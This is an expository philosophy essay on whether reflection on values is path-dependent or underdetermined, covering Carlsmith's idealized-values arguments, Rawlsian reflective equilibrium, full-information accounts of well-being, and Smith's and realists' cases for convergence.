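# Path dependence and underdetermination in reflection on values

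## What it means to ask where reflection on values leads

Many philosophers think that what a person wants now is an unreliable guide to what is good for them, and that a better guide is what they would want if they knew more and had thought it through. The values someone would hold after a specified process of learning and reflection are their idealized values. Reflection may lead a person to the same values however it goes, or the result may depend on which arguments they met first, on an arbitrary choice between two equally good ways of resolving a conflict, or on a slight difference in what they cared about at the start. Reflection is path-dependent if where it ends depends on the route it takes. Its result is underdetermined if the person's starting values and the standards of good reflection permit more than one result.

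A small case shows how the trouble starts. In the 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who holds three moral judgements:

- Letting a child drown to keep an expensive suit dry is wrong.
- Buying such a suit is permissible, even though a donation of the same sum would save a child far away.
- Nothing of moral importance separates these two cases.

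Giovanni can consistently hold any two of these, but not all three. Suppose he gives up his judgement about the drowning child. He then thinks that nobody has to ruin a suit to save a life, and his ethics requires very little of him. If he instead decides that buying the suit is wrong, the same reasoning will apply to his next purchase and the one after. Or he can decide that the cases differ. His daily life then goes on much as before, but he has to explain the difference (distance, perhaps, or the number of other people who could help), and his explanation will commit him to judgements about cases he has not yet considered.

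Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would make the last of these revisions. Without that stipulation, Giovanni might be equally confident of all three judgements and find the revisions equally good by the standards he reflects with. He would then need a tie-break, an arbitrary choice between them.

### Why people appeal to idealized values

Idealizing subjectivism is the view that something is valuable for a person because their idealized self would value it. The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) presents the direction of this explanation as a variant of the Euthyphro dilemma, Plato's question whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. An idealized self might choose something because it is good, as a good detective names the culprit because that person is guilty. Idealizing subjectivists hold instead that the choice makes the thing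 good. As Sobel (2009) puts the point for well-being in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the right sort of desire grounds the facts about what is good for someone rather than merely tracking them.

Idealizing subjectivism is attractive because it can explain how people make mistakes about what they value without assuming that values exist independently of anyone. Carlsmith's Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, unaware that the puppy is a simple robot with no consciousness. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays a little each time she trades one holiday for the next. A believer in independent values could say that such people fail to see what is worth having. An idealizing subjectivist can also call them mistaken, because they would want something different after more information or more thought. The view also connects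 what is valuable for a person to what could motivate that person to act. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the philosophers who have developed or endorsed accounts of well-being of this kind.

Railton's 1986 version shows how carefully the idealization needs to be stated. As the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes it, an ordinary person A gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of their own make-up and circumstances. This improved person, A+, then says what they would want A to want in A's actual situation. Asking what A+ wants would give odd results, because A+ is already fully informed and has no use for lessons that A may badly need.

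David Enoch has objected that subjectivists have no good reason to improve anyone's desires. In an analogy that Sobel reports, people replace a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to repair. Desires that create value would likewise seem to need no correction. Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of the thing they are considering, so that their desire responds to what it would really be like. In a careful ice-cream tasting, for example, the testers cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order, and nobody has to believe that there is a best flavour independent of what the taster likes.

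That seems a good answer for Alfred, whose desire rests on a false belief, but it helps less with Giovanni, who has three convictions that clash. He isn't missing any fact about suits or children, and it is hard to see which further fact would settle the matter. The tasting also assumes that any effect of order is a distortion to be averaged away, and whether that holds for values is part of the dispute. A subjectivist therefore needs a full reflection procedure, meaning the rules by which values change: what information the person gets, how they settle conflicts and when they stop.

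### Reflective equilibrium, temporary and final

The standard account of how to settle such conflicts began in the philosophy of logic. In 1955, Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the inferences people draw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry, he answered that a particular deduction is justified if it follows valid rules, and that the rules are valid if they more or less fit the deductions people intuitively accept. When an inference looks valid but breaks a rule, the logician has to decide which they trust more, and may then reject the inference or amend the rule. The rules also have to cohere with one another and stay simple enough to use, so one amendment can force others. The process ends when the system of rules is stable.

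Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999) applied this technique to morality and called the result reflective equilibrium, a state in which judgements about cases and general principles have been adjusted to fit each other. Rawls begins with considered judgements, the ones people make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain from the answer. Some of these, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, serve as provisional fixed points. People are much less sure about other matters, such as the right distribution of wealth, and look to principles for help. Where principles and judgements disagree, a person may revise either, going back and forth until they match.

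Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, points out that reflective equilibrium is an invented technical term and that Rawls's two main accounts of it differ. Commentators often treat the two as a single notion. For the question of where reflection leads, the important difference is how much the equilibrium has to withstand. Rawls first describes a state that is in order for the time being but "not necessarily stable", since a new case may upset it. He later describes an ideal in which the person has considered every conception of justice they might plausibly adopt and all the relevant philosophical arguments. He doubts that anyone can reach this state, and even that "all the arguments" is a well-defined collection.

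Giovanni can reach a temporary equilibrium by this evening if he drops one judgement, finds that the other two fit together, and stops worrying. That equilibrium would be final only if no future argument could change his mind. An endpoint is a set of values that the reflection procedure no longer changes. Idealizing subjectivists need an endpoint, or something close to one, for "what Giovanni would value after reflection" to mean more than what he would value on the day he happened to stop.

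Rawls asked whether the ideal equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, whether anyone could reach it, and whether the starting judgements or the course of reflection affect the resting point. He put these questions aside as "far beyond our reach". He did not need to answer them, because his aim was to show that his principles of justice did better on reflection than the familiar alternatives. People who believe in objective moral truth can also accept several equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry notes that the method may justify a moral belief without guaranteeing that it is true, so two people, or one person at two times, might justifiably disagree about a fact that does not change. The idealizing subjectivist cannot appeal to such a fact. If Giovanni has two endpoints, and endpoints are what make things valuable for him, then no further fact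 about value makes one of them correct.

### Reflection as a repeated update

Listing the steps of reflection makes it easier to see where different endpoints could come from. *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium* (Cunningham 2014) follows the philosopher Michael DePaul in dividing the method into five steps. A person starts with some moral judgements, prunes them by standards of logic and evidence, and finds principles that account for the ones that remain. They then select the most consistent combination of judgements and principles, and fit it to their background theories. They can repeat the steps as often as they like.

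Let V₀ stand for a person's initial commitments, the judgements or values with which reflection begins. Let aₜ be the argument, fact or experience they meet at step t, and let F be the reflection procedure. Then

Vₜ₊₁ = F(Vₜ, aₜ).

An endpoint is a V that F leaves alone whatever comes next, so that F(V, a) = V for every relevant a. Temporary equilibrium requires only that V fit the arguments met so far. With this notation it is possible to separate five claims that people often run together:

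1. The procedure is not fixed. More than one F has a good claim to count as ideal reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a live example: Catherine Elgin gives initial judgements a presumption in their favour, while DePaul allows a person to abandon them wholesale, as in a conversion to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche.
2. The procedure leaves ties. Even with F settled, some steps permit two or more revisions and rank none of them highest. Giovanni is in this position if he is equally confident of all three judgements.
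3. Order matters. Meeting argument a and then argument b leads to a different endpoint from meeting b and then a.
4. Small starting differences matter. Two people with almost the same V₀, who follow the same F and meet the same arguments in the same order, end up far apart.
5. The process is chaotic. Chaos is bounded, deterministic change in which tiny differences between nearby states keep growing exponentially on average.

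Only one of these claims implies another. If reflection is chaotic, then small starting differences matter, at least to where people stand later on. The converse is false, as a toy example shows. Let x measure where someone stands between complete impartiality (−1) and complete devotion to those near them (+1), and let each round of reflection replace x by (3x − x³)/2. After fourteen rounds, a person who starts at 0.01 is within a thousandth of +1, and one who starts at −0.01 is equally close to −1. The gap between them has grown from 0.02 to almost 2, but the process isn't chaotic, because both people settle down. Any two people who start on the same side of zero end up in the same place, even if they move slightly further apart at first, as people who start at 0.3 and 0.5 do.

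The example also illustrates two terms. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which a process moves, and its basin is the set of starting points from which it does so. Here +1 and −1 are attractors, and zero is the border between their basins. Someone who starts at exactly zero stays there, so zero is an endpoint by the definition above, but it is not an attractor because the slightest change would send them toward +1 or −1. An attractor also need not be an endpoint. A person who changes sides every time they reread the opposing argument may repeat the same cycle forever and never reach an endpoint. Their changes are perfectly predictable, so the process is not chaotic.

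The order in which someone hears arguments can affect their conclusions even when there are no ties. Suppose someone's rule is to accept the conclusion of any decent argument unless it contradicts something they have already accepted, and they have no opinion yet on whether distance affects what people owe one another. If they first read a case that it does not, they will reject the opposite case, and reading the two in reverse would leave them with the opposite view. The rule allows exactly one result at every step. Order makes no difference to someone who hears all the arguments before revising anything and remembers them all equally well, but they may still face a tie at the end.

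A tie need not affect the endpoint. Giovanni might toss a coin, decide that buying the suit is wrong, and a year later come across a convincing explanation of why the two cases differ. He would then go back to thinking that buying the suit is permissible, and the coin toss would not have affected his final view. Similarly, two reflection procedures can disagree about many steps and still reach the same endpoint. Showing that there was a choice along the way is therefore not enough to show that there is more than one endpoint.

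Where the difference does last, an unfixed procedure or an unbroken tie produces underdetermination. Order effects do so only if the standards of good reflection leave the order open, as they do on some accounts. Norman Daniels, as Cunningham reports, allows a person to start with judgements, principles or background theories and move among them in any order, so long as the aim is coherence. If there were one correct reading list, to be read from top to bottom, each person would have a single permissible endpoint, even if order mattered a great deal. Sensitivity to the starting point does not by itself produce underdetermination, since every exact V₀ in the toy example has exactly one endpoint. But few people's values are exact. If the most anyone can truly say of Giovanni is that he begins somewhere between −0.01 and 0.01, his starting point does not determine which way he goes.

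Chaos in reflection would be a different problem from multiple endpoints, because a process never settles while it remains chaotic. Evidence that people finish reflecting with different values is therefore not evidence of chaos.

Convergence can be intrapersonal or interpersonal. Intrapersonal convergence means that one starting point leads to the same endpoint by every permissible route. It can fail because a person reaches different equilibria at different times, or because several combinations of their judgements and principles would fit together equally well at once. Interpersonal convergence means that different starting points lead to the same endpoint. If everyone reached the same endpoint by every permissible route, each person would converge too, but Giovanni and Francene might each have exactly one endpoint and still disagree for ever. The same question arises for minds that begin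 with something less articulate than judgements. A human's or an AI's starting drives are the motivations it has before it reflects on them, and two minds with similar drives may or may not begin in the same basin.

Philosophers fall into roughly three camps on these questions. Some hold that idealized values are underdetermined and therefore unfit to be the standard for what a person should want. Others expect good reflection to lead each person to a single set of values, and perhaps everyone to the same set. A third group accepts that reflection may have several endpoints but denies that this is a serious problem.

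## The view that idealized values are underdetermined

Carlsmith has made the fullest case that idealized values are underdetermined. He begins by comparing people with an imagined robot called Clippy, which tries to make as many paperclips as possible because its programmers wrote that goal into a part of it that Carlsmith calls its utility function slot. Anyone can find out what Clippy values by looking in the slot. They can also give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal is still there, but they don't need the improved Clippy to tell them what Clippy values, because they already knew that from the slot.

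Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires, habits and ways of thinking form a tangle, and subjectivists appeal to idealization to get something as definite as Clippy's goal out of it. The reflection procedure therefore partly creates the values it produces. Nobody can require it to leave a person's real values alone, because no finished set of them exists before reflection, or to reach the right answer, because on this view an answer is right only because the procedure reaches it. Still, some procedures are plainly unacceptable. A blow to the head or some careful rewiring could make almost anyone want above all to eat bricks, but no subjectivist would conclude that bricks had been valuable for that person all along.

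The assumption is open to dispute, as Carlsmith says, and an idealizer can accept a weaker version of it. Someone without a complete set of final goals may still love their children so steadily that no acceptable procedure could remove that love. Only the rest of their values would then be underdetermined.

### What full information leaves open

One way to choose a reflection procedure is to look for something that good reflection would include whatever the person thought of it. The usual proposal is full information, which is obviously useful for correcting mistakes about means. In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), Bernard Williams describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix the tonic with petrol that he believes is gin. Better information would stop him without affecting his liking for gin. Alfred, with his robot puppy, is in much the same position. But Carlsmith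 offers eight examples to make idealization attractive, and he thinks Alfred's is basically the only one of this simple kind. Two of the others involve people who have no facts wrong. Denny knows that the $10,000 he is about to spend on a grand piano would probably save several lives if he gave it to the Against Malaria Foundation, and he would give it away if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want this.

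Carlsmith has more sympathy with another reason for full information. A fully informed person has everything the world can give them, and doesn't need to delay a decision in case they learn something new. But subjectivists usually accept Hume's view that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If that is true of the facts a person knows now, it should be true of all the facts, so Giovanni would still be conflicted with full information.

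In his reply to Enoch, Sobel explains more exactly what information is for. A desire that rests on a false picture of a thing is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. The person needs what Sobel, following Sidgwick, calls a "perfect forecast" of each option, emotional as well as intellectual. This rationale even covers Denny, who lacks the forecast until he pictures the lives he could save. It is less helpful for choosing between idealizations, since Harriet could foresee her colleague's misery perfectly and still both want it and wish she didn't.

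Full information also doesn't determine the order in which the information arrives. Carlsmith suspects that order could matter because it matters so much in ordinary life. For example, a man falls in love with a woman who reads the Stoics. He moves to Delaware with her for her medical residency, starts reading Seneca, befriends her libertarian friends, and a few years later has values he would not have had if he had met someone else. An idealized self would eventually read every book and meet every acquaintance, but the earlier ones might change how it responded to the later ones.

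Two of Carlsmith's cases make the difficulty more specific. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now regards the book as close to brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. In the other case, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come out believing that nothing is better than being in it. The machine acts on their brains as travel, good food and romantic love do, only more strongly. A man who now cares about many things besides pleasure knows that he would come out agreeing with them. He could describe the change as an addiction or as the discovery of how good those experiences are.

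To separate persuasion from manipulation, Carlsmith considers asking whether the method would have worked with any content. An orator who could convince an audience of anything is a poor source of values. But attachment to a home town or a family fails this test too, since people would have loved other towns and families had they grown up with them, and few would want reflection to remove such love. The egoist novel might well pass, since it may work only because of its content.

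Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, suggests a better reply in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong. An idealized version of Yudkowsky should know that he would think heroin a wonderful idea if he were addicted to it, but it need not share that enthusiasm or count it as a reason to supply the drug. On this approach, a person uses their present values to judge the experiences they might have, including the new desires those experiences would create. The man can then learn exactly what the machine would do to him without adopting the opinion he would hold afterwards.

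The reply deals with the machine, but if present values are always the standard for judging changes, then no book or experience can properly change what a person cares about most deeply. Many people have been through changes of that kind that they would not want to undo. The idealizer therefore has to say which present values to use as the standard and when they should give way, which is another choice of procedure that full information doesn't settle.

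### Whether one mind can take in every life

Since the late 1980s, critics of full information had been raising a different problem, that it may not be possible to give anyone full information. David Velleman argued in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that different representations may lead to different desires. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation or that one in ten dies. An idealizer can answer that a fully informed patient would see that the two statements are equivalent and react to both in the same way.

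That answer is convincing for survival rates, where the difference in wording is clearly irrelevant. It is harder to apply to the vividness of a representation, as Carlsmith's own examples show. Denny's values supposedly improve when he pictures the lives at stake and feels more. Another character, Ernesto, is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his hand. If he could step back and feel less, he would want himself to do it. Most people would agree with both corrections, but no fact about malaria or boulders determines that Denny should reflect with more feeling and Ernesto with less.

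Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach was unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author present it, his argument rests on the claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. Sobel's example is that someone who has kissed many times can't experience another kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone would.

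The idealized self might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, particularly if the person remembering has a quite different outlook from the one who lived it. The process might also drive the idealized self mad. And since its opinions would change over time, its versions at different moments might give conflicting advice.

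Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by thinking about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, uses the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing one of these lives means developing or stifling certain sensibilities, whereas choosing a flavour of ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. An ordinary person must already have a certain character to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so easily that they might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

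Norlin answers that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern collects several other replies. Anton Tupa thinks a judge can know what a life is like without adopting the outlook of the person living it, and Gerald Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let one mind appreciate different viewpoints. gwern replies that Sobel asks for a judge who never errs. No agent following any ethical theory could meet that standard, so failing to meet it is not a special problem for this theory.

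A commenter on the same post compares two one-day lives. Alice spends the day reading a good book, and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which is better. As gwern points out, being able to rank some lives doesn't mean being able to rank all of them, but another commenter asks why a theory of well-being should rank them all. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for that person.

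Norlin also notes that an idealizer can ask for less than full information, such as everything that the person is capable of knowing. This avoids the impossible adviser but makes underdetermination more likely. Full information at least seemed to be a single body of knowledge, whereas what people are capable of knowing depends partly on what they have already done. Someone who has lived as a monk since childhood may be able to know things about solitude that a parent of five never could, and the parent may be able to know things about family life that the monk never could. There may then be several stocks of knowledge that a person could acquire, none of which they could enlarge further and none of which contains all the others.

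The parliamentary model, which crazy88 and the co-author adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also avoids overburdening a single mind. A simulation produces many versions of the person, who start at different times and develop along different paths. Some of these versions then vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to live every life or lose their memory, and disagreement between advisers is no longer a difficulty because the parliament is designed to settle it. But somebody has to decide which versions get seats. The two authors remark that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, filling the seats at random could leave mad versions to do the voting.

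They defend the model only as a rough guide to what someone values. They have in mind Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. A rough guide can be useful even if its details are arbitrary, but an arbitrary allocation of seats is a bigger problem for a subjectivist who says that the vote makes things valuable.

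Several of these replies depend on a mind much more capable than a human one, and Carlsmith thinks this creates another problem. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines, which compute something that ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be an enormous mistake. Ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he still has to ask whether that process would improve him or replace him with someone else. A similar process could turn a dog into a mind the size of a galaxy, and it would be strange for a vet to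 treat that mind's opinion as the dog's.

The idealizer can fairly say that strangeness isn't evidence of error. A child would find most adult concerns baffling, yet growing up doesn't replace the child with someone else. Some distortions in a superior mind look easy to remove. Sobel worried that an idealized self might see ordinary life the way someone might see their own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that their ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suggests that this mistake comes from the human habit of judging each state as a gain or loss relative to the current one, with losses counting about two to two and a half times as much as gains. Because this habit already produces inconsistent choices, any process that makes a person's preferences coherent would have to remove it. Galaxy Joe's taste for mirrored machines is harder to diagnose because it involves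 no identifiable inconsistency.

### Whether good reasoning settles the rest

Standards of good reasoning may not resolve a conflict between values that the facts leave open, because people can seek reflective equilibrium with more weight on simple principles or more on judgements about particular cases, and the results can differ. Carlsmith considers the philosopher Nick Beckstead's suggestion to use whatever balance works in subjects that have right answers. On this view, if simple theories tend to be true in physics, people should favour simple theories in ethics too. But the reason to favour simple theories in physics is that they tend to be true, and a subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth in ethics for them to capture. People may like simple principles anyway, but then the standard depends on their preference.

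Williams doubted that "good reasoning" has precise limits. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from what already motivates them, which includes their loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as their desires. Besides finding means to ends, people deliberate when they schedule two aims so that both can be satisfied, consider which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or decide what would make for an entertaining evening. Imagining an option in more detail can also create a new desire or destroy an old one.

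Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character who hates everything about military life but whose family insists that he join the army as his ancestors did. Suppose they describe the family's history so movingly that he comes to want to join. They may have helped him imagine something he had never taken seriously, or they may simply have worn him down. Williams would not expect a rule to settle every such case. He writes that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion".

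*The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* identifies two sources of this indeterminacy in Williams's work. One is that deliberation is guided by imagination rather than by rules. The other is that a person's motivations may themselves be indefinite, which would remain true even if deliberation followed strict rules. In terms of the update Vₜ₊₁ = F(Vₜ, aₜ), the role of imagination makes F indeterminate, and indefinite motivations make V₀ indeterminate. Dannenberg's *An Indeterminate Conception of Practical Reasoning* defends the indeterminacy of F by appealing to ideals of honesty in how people deal with one another.

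Williams thought that the vagueness was not a problem for his theory, and he seems right given his question. He wanted to know when someone has *a* reason to do something, and people often have a reason to do something but stronger reasons not to. If one sound line of thought would lead Owen to join the army and another would lead him not to, he may have some reason to join and some reason not to. An idealizing subjectivist, however, wants to know which of the two lives is more valuable for Owen. Two sound lines of thought with opposite conclusions do not answer that unless there is some further way to combine them or choose between them.

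### Letting the person choose the procedure

Subjectivists may think the right way to idealize a person depends on that person, just as what is valuable for them does. On this view, each person should reflect by whatever procedure they actually accept. Coherent extrapolated volition partly follows this approach, since it asks what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were".

But people's wishes about reflection conflict just as their other wishes do. Someone may admire both the person who follows an argument wherever it goes and the person who never lets an argument shake their loyalty to a friend. Carlsmith suspects that idealizers picture everyone as already running a definite program for working out their values, which only needs time to finish. He doubts that most people have one. A man called Bob might set up different procedures for reflecting in different situations,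 depending on the weather, his breakfast or the books he happened to read first. If Bob then had to say which of these situations best represented his real plan, his answer might depend on his breakfast too. The idealizer can hope that Bob's preferences about reflection are steadier than this, and some people's may be. Whether they are is a question of psychology, which can't be settled by defining idealized values.

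Letting these preferences decide also needs a justification. Harriet desires that her colleague suffer and also desires not to have that desire. The usual idealization keeps the second desire and removes the first, and Carlsmith asks why one should outrank the other merely because it is about a desire. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests treating them more equally by counting a person's ideals among their other motivations. This avoids giving ideals an unexplained authority, but it gives Harriet's two desires the same standing again, so something still has to settle the conflict between them.

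People can also be wrong about how to reflect. If Giovanni trusts a method and then learns that it would make him give up something he cherishes, he can take that result as a sign that something is wrong with the method. He could not do this if his present opinions about method were beyond criticism. Other people's preferred methods may look worse. Some would settle their beliefs early and close off further inquiry, leaving themselves ignorant or deceived for good. Others would happily stare at a pattern of pixels that could rewrite their values.

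Rosati has proposed a more careful standard. As Sobel describes it, the desires that count are those a person would have under conditions they find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. This keeps the connection with the actual person and rules out procedures that appeal to them only when they are drunk or confused. It would not rule out every kind of self-deception, since a sober person may still choose to keep a closed mind. A person may also favor different procedures on different days, even when sober on both.

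### Letting the idealized person choose it

Defining the right idealization procedure as the one a person would choose after idealization is circular, because nobody can work out what an idealized person would choose without first deciding how to idealize them. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to adopt whichever one would win under the best voting system. The same problem arises for the claim that someone who would choose the pixels wouldn't choose them if they were thinking more clearly.

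One could break out of the circle by accepting any procedure that ratifies itself, meaning that someone with the values it produces would choose it as the right way to idealize their values. Carlsmith objects that this test is far too easy to pass. Suppose a treatment reliably makes people want nothing except paperclips. Someone who has had the treatment wants as many paperclips as possible, sees that it leads people to make them, and so approves of it. The same reasoning works for almost any goal that a treatment could instil. The test excludes a few procedures, such as brainwashing that instils a hatred of brainwashing, but a huge number of others with nothing in common would pass.

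An idealizer could require approval beforehand as well as afterwards. The egoist novel fails this test because the altruist rejects it in advance, and the paperclip treatment fails it for nearly everyone. But a bigot may also reject in advance a book that would cure his bigotry, and many people would want an acceptable procedure to include that book. A gentler version proceeds in small steps, and the person at each stage approves the next step. Carlsmith accepts that he would trust a careful process of this sort more than his present self. But many small steps can still take someone far from their starting values, and at some stages the person might approve of two different next steps.

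Carlsmith also can't say where the checking should stop. Suppose that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided they never take a step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of thinking about it. He asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of supervisors. Any particular process might contain a mistake that a longer one would catch. This matters because the result is supposed to be the truth about what is valuable for him, and it wouldn't matter much if he only needed good advice.

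A natural reply is that a process with no last step can still approach a limit, as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approaches 1. If Carlsmith's conclusions converged as the copies and the years increased, an idealizer could define his values as the limit. Carlsmith grants this, but points out that somebody would still have to decide which process to extend without limit. That decision could affect the answer. Suppose that after c copies have thought for y years, they give strangers a weight of c/(c + y). The weight approaches 1 if copies are added while the number of years stays fixed, but approaches 0 if years are added while the number of copies stays fixed. There is no reason to think that reflection follows this formula, but the example shows that "as much reflection as possible" might not pick out a single result.

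### How far apart the endpoints could be

These arguments don't yet show that a person's endpoints would differ very much. If Rosati's argument and much of Sobel's succeed, there is no fully informed adviser, so the idealizer has no endpoint at all rather than two very different ones. The circularity objection shows that a person's approval can't single out one procedure, but the remaining procedures might still produce nearly the same values. Williams's vague boundary is also compatible with similar endpoints, because it may be unclear whether a line of thought counts as deliberation even if it leads to the same place as the others.

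The examples with very distant endpoints mostly involve procedures that nobody would call ideal. Brain surgery, paperclip treatments and hypnotic pixels could lead a person to any values, and an idealizer can exclude them without a complete theory of reflection, just as people can recognise a bald man without knowing exactly how many hairs baldness allows. As the standards of good reflection become stricter, the remaining procedures have a better claim to be ideal, but there is less reason to expect them to lead to very different values. Carlsmith himself thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing helium.

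The egoist novel is a more serious case because reading a novel is an ordinary part of good reflection, and egoism is very different from altruism. But Carlsmith simply stipulates that the novel converts its readers. To get two endpoints, he would also have to suppose that they remain egoists after reading every reply to it. A reader who became an egoist and later changed back would still reach the same endpoint. The bliss machine has the same weakness unless its effect on the brain is permanent, in which case using it seems more like surgery than reflection.

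Even a modest difference between endpoints could matter when a choice has large enough effects. Two idealized versions of Joe might agree that he should keep his promises, give to charity and avoid torturing cats, while one gives slightly more weight to conscious happiness and the other to whatever the mirrored machines compute. They would give him the same advice nearly every day of his life. But if he had a galaxy to fill, one would tell him to fill it with puppies and the other with mirrored machines. The distance between two sets of values therefore depends partly on what the person has the power to do.

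The philosophical arguments give good reason to doubt that ideal reflection has a single endpoint by definition, but much weaker reason to expect that acceptable ways of reflecting would lead the same person to very different values. Whether they would depends on how minds respond to arguments and experiences, and on whether early differences last, which simulations and experiments can at least begin to test. Carlsmith, who concludes that people must in the end partly choose their values for themselves, calls this an empirical question. He guesses that the endpoint of a person's deliberation would be fairly sensitive to its starting point.

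## The view that reflection converges

Unlike Carlsmith, some philosophers and writers on AI expect good reflection to make people's values converge. They give several reasons, each of which supports convergence among a different group.

Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. If careful reasoning can discover such facts, careful reasoners should come to agree about them. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes a hopeful passage from Derek Parfit, who thought that religious belief had held moral reasoning back and that secular ethics was still too young for anyone to know whether it would reach the sort of agreement found in mathematics. Such convergence would include every being that could follow the arguments, whatever it wanted at first. According to Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*,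 many philosophers hold that realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant non-moral facts. Realists who accept that condition have to expect convergence, but those who think some moral facts may be beyond anyone's reach do not.

Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) predicts an equally wide convergence, but derives it from what it is to be fully rational.

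A more modest reason to expect convergence is that humans share a common nature. People nearly everywhere love their children, resent cheats and fear pain, so they start reflecting from similar concerns, and an argument that persuades one of them has a fair chance of persuading another. A commenter on the forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects a lot of convergence on whether it is bad to enslave people, and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Convergence on this basis might not extend beyond humans.

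The need to cooperate might produce agreement even between beings with very different natures. Two villages on the same bay, one devoted to its god and the other to racing boats, would both need people to keep promises and leave other people's nets alone. A village that never developed such rules would probably do badly. But the villages would agree only on those rules, and only while they needed other people's help. They could reflect for centuries without agreeing on whether boats or gods matter more.

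Intrapersonal convergence would require only that a person's own commitments were strong enough to lead them to the same values whichever permissible path their reflection took. Most arguments for convergence are meant to show more than this.

### Smith's argument from rationality

*Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the problem in Smith's title as how moral statements can be objective and also move people to act, if motivation comes from each person's own desires. Smith answers that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that fully rational people would all have the same desires. Moral statements can then motivate people through these desires and still be objective, because fully rational people would agree.

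Smith's idea of full rationality is close to Williams's idea of sound deliberation, which uses all the relevant facts and no false beliefs. Smith also requires that the agent not be depressed or apathetic, and that their desires as a whole be coherent and justified. He doesn't require them to reach any particular conclusion. If he did, convergence would be trivial, because anyone who disagreed would not count as fully rational.

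Two people can share a desire by wanting the same outcome, as when Ann and Ben both want Ben to have the larger slice of cake. Their desires can also have the same *de se* content, meaning content about oneself, as when each wants the larger slice for themselves, even though the outcomes they want are incompatible. Smith has the second kind of sharing in mind, so two fully rational parents who each want their own child to get the last place at a school would have converged in his sense but would still be rivals. In *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, Howard (2024) examines the apparent tension between Smith's claim that ideal desires are the same for everyone and his acceptance of special reasons such as those of a parent.

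Tastes look like an obvious counterexample. Smith prefers beer to wine, and it is hard to believe that full rationality would change this. He replies that a taste is part of a person's circumstances. He can agree with a wine drinker that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar with good wine, so they don't really disagree. Sobel thinks this is a good reply for tastes, but he points out, following Allan Gibbard, that people don't treat all their preferences as tastes. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal rather than a taste, because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be.

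Ideals make full convergence much harder. Dressing well is an ideal for people who want to be well dressed even if they stop caring about clothes, and just a taste for others. Smith's rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and also share every ideal. These include personal ideals, which people choose for themselves without thinking it irrational or immoral for others to reject them, so two people could agree about all of morality and still not fully converge.

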